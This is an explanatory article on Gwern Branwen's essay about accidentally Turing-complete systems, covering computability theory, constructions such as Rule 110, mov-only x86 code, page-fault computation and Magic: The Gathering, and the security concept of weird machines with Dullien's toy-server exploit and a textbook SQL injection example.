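# Gwern's "Surprisingly Turing-Complete": accidental computation and weird machines

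## The essay and what Turing-complete means

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* is an online essay by Gwern Branwen about systems that can run any computer program although nobody designed them to. Branwen is a pseudonymous researcher and writer who runs a personal website on AI, psychology and statistics. He began the essay in 2012, and it drew 61 comments when it was posted to the forum Hacker News in October 2015. He still adds examples, including one he dates to February 2026, a processor built in CSS, the language that styles web pages.

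Branwen argues that the ability to run any program is hard to avoid, even in systems not designed for it, and that a designer who wants a useful system without that ability has to work to keep it out. The catalogue is his evidence, and he also uses it to warn about security, since a document format that can run programs can run an attacker's programs.

Branwen loosely defines Turing-completeness as the ability to compute any program of interest "under some simple representation of input & output". The exact definition is longer, and it matters here because some systems only nearly meet it.

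### From logic gates to Turing machines

A logic gate performs one operation on single bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. Enough gates, wired together without loops, can compute any function of n input bits, but n is fixed for each circuit. Each gate has at most two inputs, so a circuit of s gates can take in at most 2s bits. For example, computing the parity of a string means determining whether it contains an odd number of 1s. One circuit can do this for five-bit strings and a larger one for six-bit strings, but no single circuit can do it for strings of every length, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak explains in a textbook chapter, *Functions with Infinite domains, Automata, and Regular expressions*. By contrast, the multiplication method that children learn in school works for numbers of any length.

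A finite-state machine removes that limit. It has a fixed number of states, reads its input one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state based on that symbol and its current state. Computing parity takes two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and every 1 switches between them. The same machine works for input of any length. Gates can form such a machine if their outputs feed back in as inputs at the next clock tick, and c bits of memory give at most 2^c states.

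A finite-state machine cannot store an amount of information that grows with its input. Suppose one with C states could recognise palindromes. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so once 2^n exceeds C, two different strings u and v of that length must leave the machine in the same state. If each is then followed by u written backwards, the machine must accept both results or reject both, though the first is a palindrome and the second is not.

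In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that also has a fixed set of states but can both read and write on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A finite table specifies, for each combination of state and symbol under the head, what the machine writes, which state comes next, and whether it moves one cell left or right, stays put or halts. *Loops and infinity*, Barak's chapter on these machines, describes one that recognises palindromes of even length. It crosses off the first symbol, stores that symbol in its state while it moves to the far end, checks that the last symbol matches, crosses that off too, and then goes back to repeat the process. The table stays the same size however long the input is, because the memory is on the tape.

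Branwen quotes Christopher Langton, who devised the simple grid automaton now known as Langton's ant. Langton explains that an automaton that can encounter its own earlier output is potentially a Turing machine, while one that never can has only its set of states as memory.

Logic gates alone, then, do not make a system Turing-complete. Branwen is careful about this when he calls Boolean logic "a sign that more may be possible", but elsewhere he hastily infers from logic gates made of moving monsters that levels of the game *Doom* are Turing-complete. A level of fixed size holds a fixed number of gates. Unless something in the game can serve as unlimited memory, those gates can make only a finite-state machine.

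By that standard a laptop fails too, and people do raise this objection. Ladha and Singhal (2024), in their university lecture notes *Turing-Completeness*, prove that a machine with k tape cells, an alphabet Γ and a set of states Q has at most |Γ|^k · |Q| · k configurations, so a finite-state machine with that many states can do the same work. They still reject the conclusion that no real computer is Turing-complete. A computation that halts after k steps touches at most k cells, so the tape only has to be extendable, much as a person who runs out of scratch paper can get more. People usually follow this reasoning and ignore the limits of physical memory. This suits a laptop, whose limit depends on how much memory somebody bought, better than a file format that imposes a maximum size. Branwen flags such cases. For example, decoders of the JPEG XL image format appear to work on squares at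 most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely restricts what a computation inside an image could do.

### Turing-completeness as simulation

Ladha and Singhal define Turing-completeness as L(TM) ⊆ L(C), meaning that the system C can recognise every set of strings that some Turing machine can recognise. One proves this by simulation, translating any Turing machine's table and tape into the system so that the system's steps retrace the machine's. The proof is easy for Python, because a programmer can write a Turing machine simulator in it.

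A less obvious case from the same notes is plain search-and-replace. Take a Turing machine that flips every bit of its input, and write its whole situation as one string, with the letter Q marking the position of the head and an underscore for the blank at the end. Three replacement rules do the job: Q0 becomes 1Q, Q1 becomes 0Q, and Q_ disappears. On the input 101 the string runs through

Q101_ → 0Q01_ → 01Q1_ → 010Q_ → 010

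and the flipped bits remain. A machine with more states needs more letters like Q, and a leftward move needs a rule that also covers the symbol to the left of the marker. Since every step of a Turing machine changes only a small stretch of the tape around the head, rules of this sort can reproduce any Turing machine whatever.

Nobody has found a realistic system that can compute more than a Turing machine, and the Church–Turing thesis is the belief that none exists. On that view, all Turing-complete systems can compute the same things, though at different speeds. It also takes little to make a system Turing-complete. Ladha and Singhal show this with stacks, memories in which a machine can reach only the top item. A finite-state machine with one stack is more powerful than one with none, but it needs a second stack to be Turing-complete. The two stacks, placed top to top, then work as the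 two halves of a tape. A third stack adds no computing power. This gives Branwen's thesis some support that does not depend on the catalogue, since a single extra feature may be all that separates a limited machine from a universal one.

### What no program can decide

A circuit always produces an output, but a Turing machine may run forever, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will. This is the halting problem. To prove that no such method exists, suppose a procedure H correctly determined, for any program p and any input x, whether p halts on x. A programmer could then write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H's output is yes, q enters an endless loop; if it is no, q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it halts exactly when H's output is that it does not. H is therefore wrong about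 q, so no such H can exist.

Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved, among other things, that no procedure can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think it is reasonable to credit Turing with the result, with some qualification. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

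Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem is undecidable even for a single fixed machine, provided that the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program supplied to it as input. So if a document format is Turing-complete, no tool can determine for every document in that format whether the viewer will ever finish drawing it, though many individual documents may still be easy to judge.

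Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to nearly every other question about a program's behaviour. No algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property that meets two conditions, which Bruda (2020) states in lecture notes on computability. The property must be non-trivial, meaning that at least one machine has it and at least one lacks it, and extensional, meaning that it depends only on what a machine computes and not on how.

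The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. We assume that some program r has the property and that programs that never halt lack it. If they have it, the same argument works for the opposite property. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves like r. If p halts on x, the new program computes what r computes, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt, neither does the new program, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether the new program has the property therefore decides whether p halts on x.

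Branwen says that Turing-completeness explains, among other things, why a perfect antivirus program is impossible. The theorem still allows tools that classify some programs correctly and give no answer for the rest, and it doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as its length.

### Languages that always terminate

One response is to use a weaker language on purpose. File-search tools commonly accept regular expressions, which are no more powerful than finite-state machines, so no query can make the search loop forever. Barak's chapter *Restricted computational models* covers such formalisms, which compute less but leave at least some questions about their programs answerable. For general programming, David Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) proposes a discipline in which every program terminates with a result, and a compiler can reorder the evaluation without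 changing that result. Branwen adds that without Turing-completeness one "may be able to easily prove" other properties, including bounds on resources and the equivalence of two implementations of a protocol.

A language in which every program terminates cannot express some programs that do terminate, including its own interpreter. Suppose the interpreter I(p, x), which runs program p on input x, could be written in the language. Then so could d(x) = I(x, x) + 1. Running d on its own text would have to return a number equal to itself plus one, which is impossible.

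Branwen's list also overstates these gains. For any ordinary program p, a terminating language with enough arithmetic can express a function that simulates p for n steps and outputs 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This function always finishes, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n is the halting problem for p, so its equivalence with the function that always outputs 0 is undecidable in general. A guarantee of termination also doesn't limit how long a program can run. The designer of Dhall, a configuration language that always terminates, admits in *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020) that this absence gives few safety guarantees by itself, since a compact Dhall function can take longer to evaluate than the age of the universe.

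### What goes into the catalogue

Branwen is looking for accidental cases, so he leaves out anything that somebody built or picked for its computing power. He excludes FRACTRAN, a minimal language that John Conway designed to make a point about computation. He also excludes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, because Conway chose its rules from many candidates whose behaviour he compared, picking the ones that looked complex. Mechanical computers made of Lego or dominoes don't qualify either, because everybody already knows that mechanical computers work.

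Branwen also excludes most tools and games, because they no longer surprise him. Configuration formats, template systems and text editors "almost always" turn out to be Turing-complete, and many games include a scripting language for their developers and fans. If universality is hard to avoid, these ordinary tools should be the best evidence for it, but he covers them only briefly. He lists examples (the mail program Sendmail, MediaWiki templates, the text processor sed) without saying how many tools anyone has checked.

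The remaining systems did surprise Branwen, though he concedes that what is surprising "may differ from person to person". They include several games. *Age of Empires II* is listed because players can build logic gates out of villagers chasing goats; its scripting system would not have qualified it. So the test applies more to the part of a system that does the computing than to the system as a whole. Branwen includes Langton's ant but not the Game of Life, because he still finds it surprising that two rules are enough for Turing-completeness. He sets apart systems that need a person to keep clicking the only available button, such as PowerPoint animations, and keeps a separate list of possible cases. One of these combines the file commands find and mkdir within a preset width limit. The website's *‘computability’ directory* marks the source for that claim as retracted, but the essay still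 lists it as a possibility.

Branwen also lists signs that a system may be Turing-complete, under the heading "Stalking The Wily VM" (a VM, or virtual machine, is a computer that exists only in software). One sign is search-and-replace, because a few replacement rules can form a Turing machine's table, as the bit-flipping example shows. Another is anything, such as a spreadsheet cell or a pixel, that changes state according to its neighbours, because a grid of these may amount to a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. Boolean operations are a weaker sign, since they still need memory. He is also suspicious of scripting interfaces, even those that developers have tried to lock down.

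The least obvious sign is an operation whose running time nobody can predict. If it takes longer on some data than on others, the data may be controlling what it does, and an attacker or a hobbyist might use a careful encoding to turn that dependence into an if-then branch. None of these signs proves that a system is Turing-complete. Langton had good reason to suspect that his ant was universal, but by Branwen's count nobody proved it for another 14 years.

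## How unlikely systems are shown to compute

People usually prove that a system is Turing-complete by using it to simulate a simpler system that is already known to be universal, rather than by building a Turing machine from scratch. This works because a system that can simulate a universal system can also simulate every Turing machine. Wolfram Science, the website of Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, describes the proof for the cellular automaton Rule 110 this way. Rule 110 has since become a popular system to simulate, and Branwen's entries on SVG images, CSS and the JPEG XL format all refer to it.

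### Rule 110

Rule 110 works on a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All the cells update together, and each new value depends on the cell's old value and its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. In other words, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is. Starting from a single 1, with zeros outside the five cells shown, three updates give

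00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010

In the first update, the third cell and its two neighbors read 001, so the cell becomes 1. In the last update, the middle cell has a 1 on each side and becomes 0. On a longer row, the pattern would keep growing to the left.

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal. Matthew Cook found the proof while working for him, and published it in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. In a later paper, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), Cook gives an explicit recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row. The recipe passes through two intermediate systems. A tag system removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds a block to the end, chosen according to the first symbol removed. A cyclic tag system is simpler still. It has two symbols, Y and N, and a fixed list of blocks that it goes through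 in rotation. At each step it removes the first symbol, and if that was a Y it appends the current block. With the list NY, Y and the starting string YN, it runs

YN → NNY → NY → Y → Y

Rule 110 has gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and collide, when the background is a suitable repeating pattern. Cook arranged them so that their collisions do the removing and appending. According to Wolfram Science's *Initial conditions [for rule 110]*, the starting row has a block repeated forever on the left that acts as clock pulses, a central stretch that encodes the string, and another block repeated forever on the right that encodes the list. Rule 110 never stops, so a pattern in the row has to signal halting. In Cook's construction, the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts.

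The proof therefore doesn't cover rows with zeros on both sides, like the one worked above. The Esolang wiki's page *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule is Turing-complete from a finite starting pattern. According to *Computational Complexities of Folding* (2024), Cook showed that it is undecidable whether a row that is periodic apart from a finite disturbance ever becomes purely periodic.

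If an infinite starting row could contain anything, somebody could write every answer into it in advance, and even an automaton that never changes anything would count as universal. *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2025) gives this reason for limiting what the row may contain, and accepts repeating backgrounds because they carry only a finite amount of information. The repeating patterns in Cook's background depend on the tag system being run, as *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out, so the background contains part of the program. Choosing one universal tag system fixes the pattern, and then only the central stretch has to change from one program to the next.

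Once Rule 110 was known to be universal, other proofs could be short. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) uses three even simpler rules, assigned in rotation to the cells of a row:

- Rule 36 makes a cell 1 only if both neighbours differ from it.
- Rule 37 does the same, but also makes a cell 1 if it and both neighbours are 0.
- Rule 5 makes a cell 1 only if both neighbours are 0.

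Each Rule 110 cell becomes a block of three cells, with 100 standing for 0 and 000 standing for 1. Three steps of the mixture then equal one step of Rule 110. For example, Rule 110 turns a row of all 1s into all 0s. In the mixture, every block starts as 000 and becomes 011, then 100, then 100 again, which is the code for 0. Checking all eight cases this way proves that the mixture can simulate Rule 110. Since Cook proved Rule 110 Turing-complete, the mixture is Turing-complete too.

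### Comparing and choosing with mov

Other constructions simulate a Turing machine directly. Most PC processors use the x86 instruction set, in which the instruction mov copies a value between memory and the registers, the processor's own small storage slots. It can't compare two values or decide what to do next. Dolan, in *mov is Turing-complete* (2013), gets a comparison out of it by treating the two values as memory addresses:

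1. Store 0 at the address given by the first value.
2. Store 1 at the address given by the second value.
3. Load whatever is now at the first address.

If the values are equal, such as 40 and 40, the second store overwrites the first and the result is 1. If they differ, such as 40 and 44, the 0 from the first store remains and the result is 0.

The program can then use that result to select between two other values. It stores them at addresses N and N+1 and loads from N plus the result, so it doesn't need a branch in the code.

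Dolan stores the Turing machine's tape as two stacks and its table as lists of transitions. Each pass through the program tests one transition. If the transition applies, the program writes the new symbol, pushes the current cell onto one stack and takes the next cell from the other. If it doesn't apply, the program runs the same instructions but pushes and pops the same stack, which leaves the tape unchanged.

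A finite list of mov instructions finishes in finite time, so the program also needs one unconditional jump at the end to send the processor back to the start. The title and Branwen's entry leave out the jump. To halt, the program reads from an invalid address and crashes. Dolan could have avoided the jump by having mov write new instructions into memory just ahead of the processor, but he considers that cheating, since those instructions could be anything. He also assumes an infinite tape and acknowledges that the address space would limit a real one. The security researcher Christopher Domas used the idea to rewrite whole programs as mov instructions. He presented the method in *The M/o/Vfuscator* (2015) as a nightmare for anyone trying to work out what a program does.

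### Computing with page faults

A stranger x86 machine computes without the processor completing any instructions. Bangert, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (2013), built it from the processor's error-handling system. A processor uses tables in memory to translate a program's addresses into physical locations. When it finds no valid entry for an address, it raises a page fault and looks up a routine to handle the problem. In this machine, the routine's address is also invalid, so trying to fetch its first instruction causes another page fault, and this can go on forever.

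Each fault changes something in memory. On 32-bit Intel processors, a fault can make the processor switch to another task, with these effects:

1. The processor loads a set of registers from memory. One of them is the stack pointer, the address of the top of a stack.
2. It pushes an error code onto that stack, which lowers the pointer by 4.
3. At the next fault it saves the registers back to memory. By then the address tables have changed, so the lowered pointer goes to a different location.

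The blog post *instruction less computation* (2015) explains that the design stores a number as a stack pointer four times as large, so that a fault copies the number and subtracts one. If the number was already 0, the push fails and causes a double fault, which has a separate entry in the processor's table. Faults thus amount to a single instruction that copies a number minus one and goes to A or, if the number was 0, writes 0 and goes to B. Bangert and colleagues argue that this instruction is enough for Turing-completeness by using it to rebuild another one-instruction computer already known to be universal.

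Intel had tried to prevent endless loops of this kind. The processor marks a task as busy on entering it and will not enter a busy task again. But the mark is in ordinary memory, and the task switch also writes to memory, so Bangert and colleagues arranged for each switch to erase the mark. Their demonstration ran Conway's Game of Life with 31 of these fault instructions per cell. Normal code set up the tables beforehand and drew each generation on the screen afterwards. The numbers in the prototype have only 10 bits, so, like a laptop, it is Turing-complete only in a loose sense.

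### A game of Magic with no choices left

*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) encodes Yurii Rogozhin's universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols in the trading card game. The game has no board on which to lay out a tape, so the tape is made of creatures. Each creature is one cell, and its type stands for the symbol, so an Aetherborn is symbol 1 and a Sliver is symbol 18. A creature dies if its toughness falls to zero, and here toughness also gives its distance from the machine's head, starting at 2 for the cell under the head. Green creatures are to the left of the head and white ones to the right.

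A step of the computation goes like this:

1. Alice, one of the two players, casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2. On the tape, only the creature under the head dies.
2. Its death triggers one of Bob's cards. Other cards have changed the wording of Bob's cards so that each one matches a line of Rogozhin's table. One of them creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which means "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".
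3. Alice's next spells add 2 to the toughness of every creature of the new one's colour, then subtract 1 from all of them. If the new creature is white, the white side of the tape moves one place away from the head and the green side one place closer, so the head has moved left.

Bob has two sets of these cards, one for each state, and a rule called phasing keeps only one set active at a time. A step normally takes four turns for each player. To change state, the machine skips a turn, so the other set is active when the next step begins. Special creatures mark the ends of the tape, and when the head reaches one, the cards create a blank cell there and move the marker further out.

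Churchill had published an earlier version in 2012, but it needed four players, and some of its cards had optional effects. A player who declined one could stop or spoil the computation. The 2019 version uses only compulsory effects. Alice starts each turn with one card in her hand, and one of Bob's cards forces her to cast it. The card then goes to the bottom of her deck, so the same spells repeat in order. She can't cast any other spell, neither player can attack, and Bob has no cards in hand. If the Turing machine halts, a blue creature appears and completes the set of colours that Alice needs to win. If it never halts, the game loops forever, which the rules count as a draw. So no algorithm can determine the winner of every game of *Magic*, even among games in which neither player has a decision left to make. Churchill and colleagues also give a tournament-legal 60-card deck that could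 set all this up on the first turn with a lucky draw.

### What counts as a demonstration

Finite memory doesn't usually disqualify a system from being called Turing-complete, but JPEG XL appears to limit the number of steps too, which is a more serious problem. Branwen reports that a 50-byte image file can run Rule 110, but the computation apparently has to fit into one of the format's squares, which are 1,024 pixels wide. A row of 1,024 cells has 2^1024 possible states, far more than any computer could work through, but if each row of pixels shows one generation of the automaton, a square has room for only 1,023 updates. A computation with a fixed number of steps and cells is no more powerful than a fixed circuit.

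In the Hacker News thread *Show HN: X86CSS* (2026), a commenter called Dylan16807 drew the same distinction about CSS, finding finite memory much easier to forgive than a limit on iterations because "a small amount of memory can go for billions of years". The commenter thought some older CSS demonstrations didn't loop properly because each step needed an extra line of HTML.

Another complaint in the thread was that some demonstrations need a person to advance each step. In 2017 Wildenhain built a Turing machine out of PowerPoint animations that advances with each click, and early versions of Rule 110 in CSS also used mouse clicks as a clock. Branwen puts such cases in a separate category, though he grants that the user contributes "no logical or computational power". He also puts *Magic* there, but notes in a footnote that the 2019 version forces every action.

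Branwen's concession seems more important than his category. If there is only one thing to click, the click carries no information and a motor could do it, but a player who has to choose the right move supplies information. Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, simulate a Turing machine within a single turn of a newer card game, *Riftbound*. Their player follows a prescribed strategy rather than making forced moves, and they assume that the opponent doesn't interfere. They sensibly exclude strategies such as working out in one's head whether a Turing machine halts and then conceding if it does, since the game would contribute nothing. A strategy may depend only on the state of the game, but it can be any function of that state, so the player's instructions could be doing some of the computing. That makes *Riftbound* a weaker example than *Magic*, where the cards contain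 the whole table.

For CSS, the argument about clicking is now out of date. In February 2026 Lyra Rebane released *x86CSS*, a stylesheet that emulates most of the 8086, the 1978 Intel processor that began the x86 family. It runs C programs that an ordinary compiler has turned into machine code. CSS normally prevents a variable from being updated using its own value, so a stylesheet can't simply count upwards. Rebane's workaround, which she explains in her talk *Putting the C in CSS Crimes*, adapts a trick that Jane Ori discovered in 2023. An animation that runs through the numbers 0 to 3 acts as a clock. At successive ticks, the stylesheet copies variable a into b, then b into c, and then puts the result of a calculation on c back into a. If the calculation is "add one", a counts upwards for as long as the page is open. Rebane replaced that calculation with one that carries out a processor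 instruction.

Ori's version required the user to keep the mouse over part of the page. Rebane's requires no action from the user, but it works only in browsers based on Chromium, such as Chrome. It still uses a clock, which the stylesheet now provides, although Branwen writes that Chrome has apparently removed the need for one. The page also includes a script that supplies a faster and steadier clock, but the program runs even with scripts turned off.

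The emulator runs at about 5 Hz, according to the summary of Rebane's talk, compared with 5 MHz for the original 8086. At that rate, it takes between eleven and twelve days to do one second of the 8086's work. It has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default, which anyone who builds a copy can increase.

Rebane's emulator, x86CSS, doesn't need an outside clock, but she never accepted that needing one should disqualify a system. Posting as rebane2001, she argued that nearly all modern technology needs one. Dylan16807 replied that a system that already has power shouldn't need a second source to keep going, but agreed that x86CSS passes every test.

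Claims that rest on logic gates alone are harder to defend. Branwen writes that heart cells interact "in a way allowing logic gates and hence TC", but the "hence" doesn't follow, as it didn't for *Doom*. He is more careful about optical illusions that work like logic gates, noting that they lack a working memory. Gates can start a proof if they can form a repeating pattern. The new value of a Rule 110 cell is 1 when the centre or right cell is 1 and the three cells are not all 1, which takes only a few gates to compute. An endless row of such circuits, each connected to its neighbours, would be Rule 110. Hull and Zakharevich did something similar with folded paper, as described in *Computational Complexities of Folding*. Their crease pattern repeats forever apart from a finite disturbance, like Cook's starting row. A proof for heart cells would need a similar arrangement or some other form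 of unlimited memory.

### Peano and Presburger arithmetic

The first entry in Branwen's list needs a different kind of correction. He writes that Peano arithmetic is Turing-complete because it has addition and multiplication, and that Presburger arithmetic isn't because it lacks multiplication. Both are sets of axioms about the natural numbers, which don't carry out computations. Addition and multiplication alone also don't make a system Turing-complete, because calculating a sum or product always finishes, and a Turing-complete system must allow computations that never do.

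With both addition and multiplication, a statement of arithmetic can describe the whole history of a Turing machine's run, encoded as a single number. "This machine halts" becomes "there is a number that encodes a halting run of this machine". An algorithm that could tell which statements of arithmetic are true would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Nor can an algorithm decide which statements are provable from Peano's axioms. With addition alone, statements can still express facts such as "every number is either even or odd", but they can't encode arbitrary runs. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any given statement of this kind is true.

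The axioms of Peano arithmetic do not run by themselves, but one can get a computer from them by adding a procedure that searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof that a given machine halts. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) uses a similar search to connect the card game to arithmetic. The players choose numbers over several rounds, and the Turing machine made of cards then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers.

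## What a weird machine is, and how it differs from Turing-completeness

The page-fault machine is named after the "weird machine", a term from computer security. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who helped build the page-fault machine, introduced the term in a 2009 talk, according to his web page *What are Weird Machines?*. He meant a machine that an attacker discovers inside a target and programs by sending it carefully chosen input. In the slides for a shorter version of the talk, *Hacking & Computer Science* (2010), he wrote that a complex system contains "One intended machine, endless weird machines".

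*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to an old kind of attack, the buffer overflow. A program copies input into a fixed area of memory without checking the input's length, and the excess overwrites the address to which the current function will return. At first, attackers used this to jump to code they had included in the input. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer showed that they could jump to code already in memory instead, and by 2000 others were chaining pieces of that code into longer programs.

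Bratus and colleagues call the borrowed pieces "weird instructions". One comes from a memory allocator, the code that hands out blocks of memory and keeps its records in headers between them. If an overflow replaces a block's header, freeing that block makes the allocator write four bytes of the attacker's choice to an address the attacker also chose. An exploit combines such instructions, and Bratus and colleagues regard it as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people thought it couldn't.

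### Dullien's definitions

The security researcher Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, took up the term in a 2011 talk and defined it precisely in his 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. His example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If a user sends a pair with a new password, the server stores it. If a user sends a stored password with any nonzero number, the server outputs the matching secret and deletes the stored pair.

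Dullien starts with the intended finite-state machine, which is the software as the programmer meant it to work. For the server, each possible set of stored pairs is one state. Dullien needs this ideal version because nobody can say what a bug is without knowing what the software should do. The actual program is an emulator, which imitates the intended machine on an ordinary processor.

He then divides the processor's possible states into three groups:

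- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. Several sane states can represent the same one, since the server could store the same pairs in a different order.
- A transitory state occurs on the way from one sane state to the next, for example when the server has written a password to memory but not yet the secret. It has to lead to the intended next state whatever input arrives, and before the server outputs anything.
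- A weird state is any other state, such as one in which two entries have the same password.

Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but hardware faults and damaged files can also produce them. The program usually doesn't detect the weird state and keeps applying its normal operations to it, though they weren't designed for it. Dullien calls the result the weird machine. It stops if the program happens to return to a sane or transitory state.

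An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. To use it, an attacker steers the software into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird state, and then sends inputs that make it violate the property. A bug that produces nonsense is an exploit only if the nonsense breaks a security property.

An attacker can't change the server's code but can choose what to send, and each input makes the server store, retrieve or refuse something. A series of inputs is therefore a program, a list of instructions that the server carries out on its own memory. Dullien writes that the programmer and the attacker each see what they control as the program and everything else as data, and that the two views are mathematically equivalent. Normally this gives the attacker no advantage, because every list of instructions leads only to states that the programmer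 allowed for. But in a weird state, the same instructions can do things that nobody planned.

The attacker has to work out what a weird machine's instructions do by studying the program, and the instructions are often very awkward to use. It is also hard to tell in advance how many weird states an attacker can reach. Dullien thinks this may be why experts have so often wrongly declared bugs harmless.

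### One flipped bit, two servers

Dullien writes the server in two ways to find out whether the choice of data structure affects security, and tests both with a game. A defender stores one randomly chosen pair, and the attacker may send inputs before and after. With n inputs in total, the attacker's chance of obtaining the secret should be at most n/2^32, no better than guessing. Dullien then gives the attacker an unrealistically strong power. Once the pair is in memory, the attacker may pause the server at any moment and flip one bit anywhere outside the registers (the first seven memory cells).

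One version of the server uses linked lists. Each entry takes up three cells, which hold a password, a secret and a pointer to the next entry. A separate list keeps track of free entries. If we number the cells after the registers from 0, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker stores three pairs, in cells 0 to 8. The defender's pair goes into cells 9 to 11.
2. The attacker retrieves the second and third pairs and stores two new ones in their place. Cell 5 now points to the entry that starts at cell 6. The defender's entry comes earlier in the list than these two, so damage to that pointer won't cut it off.
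3. The attacker flips the last bit of the pointer, which changes it from 6 to 7.
4. The server now treats cells 7 to 9 as an entry. Its "password" is a secret that the attacker chose, so the attacker can send it. The server outputs the contents of cell 8 and frees the entry by writing the address of the next free one, 12, into cell 9. This overwrites the defender's password.
5. The attacker sends 12 as the password and receives the defender's secret.

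After the flip, the whole exploit is just two inputs long.

The other version keeps the pairs in a flat array and searches it from start to end. It has no pointers, so a flip can only change a password or a secret. If it changes a password the attacker knows, the attacker could have got the same result without the flip by retrieving the secret and storing it again under the changed password. Putting it back in the same slot might require filling as many as 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and emptying them afterwards, which takes up to 9,998 extra inputs. Dullien rounds this up to 10,000. If the attacker doesn't know the password, they won't know the changed one either, so the flip doesn't help them.

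Some flips do lead to weird states, in which two entries share a password or a secret has become 0. But an attacker can't do much with this weird machine. Each further input either leaves the anomaly unchanged or removes it, and the attacker could get all the same outputs without the flip.

An attacker who flips a bit and sends n inputs therefore has a chance of success of at most (n + 10,000)/2^32. The extra 10,000 adds about two in a million to that limit. Dullien concludes that the flip helps the attacker less than learning one bit of the secret would, but his inequality doesn't prove this for attacks of fewer than 10,000 inputs.

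The proof also depends on two lemmas that Dullien leaves unproved, saying they are easy to verify from the code. One is meant to list everything a flip can do, but it leaves out something the code allows. The array server deletes a pair by setting the password to 0, but it leaves the secret in memory. Flipping a bit of that 0 brings the secret back under a new password, such as 1. This doesn't help the attacker in the game, because only the attacker retrieves secrets and so has already seen every deleted one. On a server with several users, it would expose secrets that other people had already collected.

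Even so, the comparison shows that two programs for the same intended machine can differ greatly in how exploitable they are. It also shows the limits of control-flow integrity, a defence that prevents a program from making jumps the programmer didn't intend, because the attack on the linked lists involves no such jump. Dullien prefers defences that detect weird states and stop the program quickly, because an attacker can often get around a defence that blocks only one technique.

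### Why computing power is a separate question

Turing-completeness concerns what a system can compute, while exploitation depends on which states an attacker can reach. A web browser's JavaScript engine is Turing-complete by design, but as long as it runs a script correctly, it stays in the states its programmers intended, however complicated the script is. Every step of the *Magic* construction is legal under the game's rules, so the game never enters a weird state either. The linked-list server has a small fixed memory, yet an attacker needs only two inputs to extract a secret from it.

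People often conflate weird machines with Turing-completeness. In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, Branwen writes that systems become accidentally Turing-complete through "weird machines" that people can rebuild from their parts. This is close to Bratus's broad use of the term but doesn't fit Dullien's definition, which requires the program to have gone wrong. Security researchers also like to prove that an attack technique is Turing-complete to show how powerful it is. In a 2018 post quoted in *Someone is wrong on the Internet* (Durusau, 2018), Dullien objected that academic papers on exploits were misusing the term. An attacker usually wants to read or change something that should be out of reach, and being able to compute any function doesn't guarantee that.

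In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) agree that Turing-completeness is not an attacker's ultimate goal. They argue that attackers want to program their attacks easily and efficiently. They define exploits using the source code instead of Dullien's intended machine, which often exists only in a programmer's head. A compiler translates source code into a lower-level target language. An attack on the translated program is an exploit if nothing written in the source language could have made the original program behave the same way.

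Their simplest example is SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases. In the source program, someone enters a whole number and gets back the user record with that number. The translated program builds the query as text and appends whatever was typed. If somebody types "0 OR true", the condition is true for every record, so the database returns the whole table. No whole number could have done this in the source program, so the input is an exploit.

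Paykin and colleagues criticise Dullien's state machines for hiding a language's abstractions, such as the difference between a number and a piece of text. They also say that he would count harmless tricks as exploits, such as a C program reading two neighbouring 32-bit numbers as one 64-bit number, which the C standard doesn't define but which may work fine. This criticism seems unfair, because Dullien's definition of an exploit requires a violated security property. A better objection is that his definition misses faults that move a program directly from one sane state to another by a transition the intended machine doesn't have, although his proof for the array server does cover these faults.

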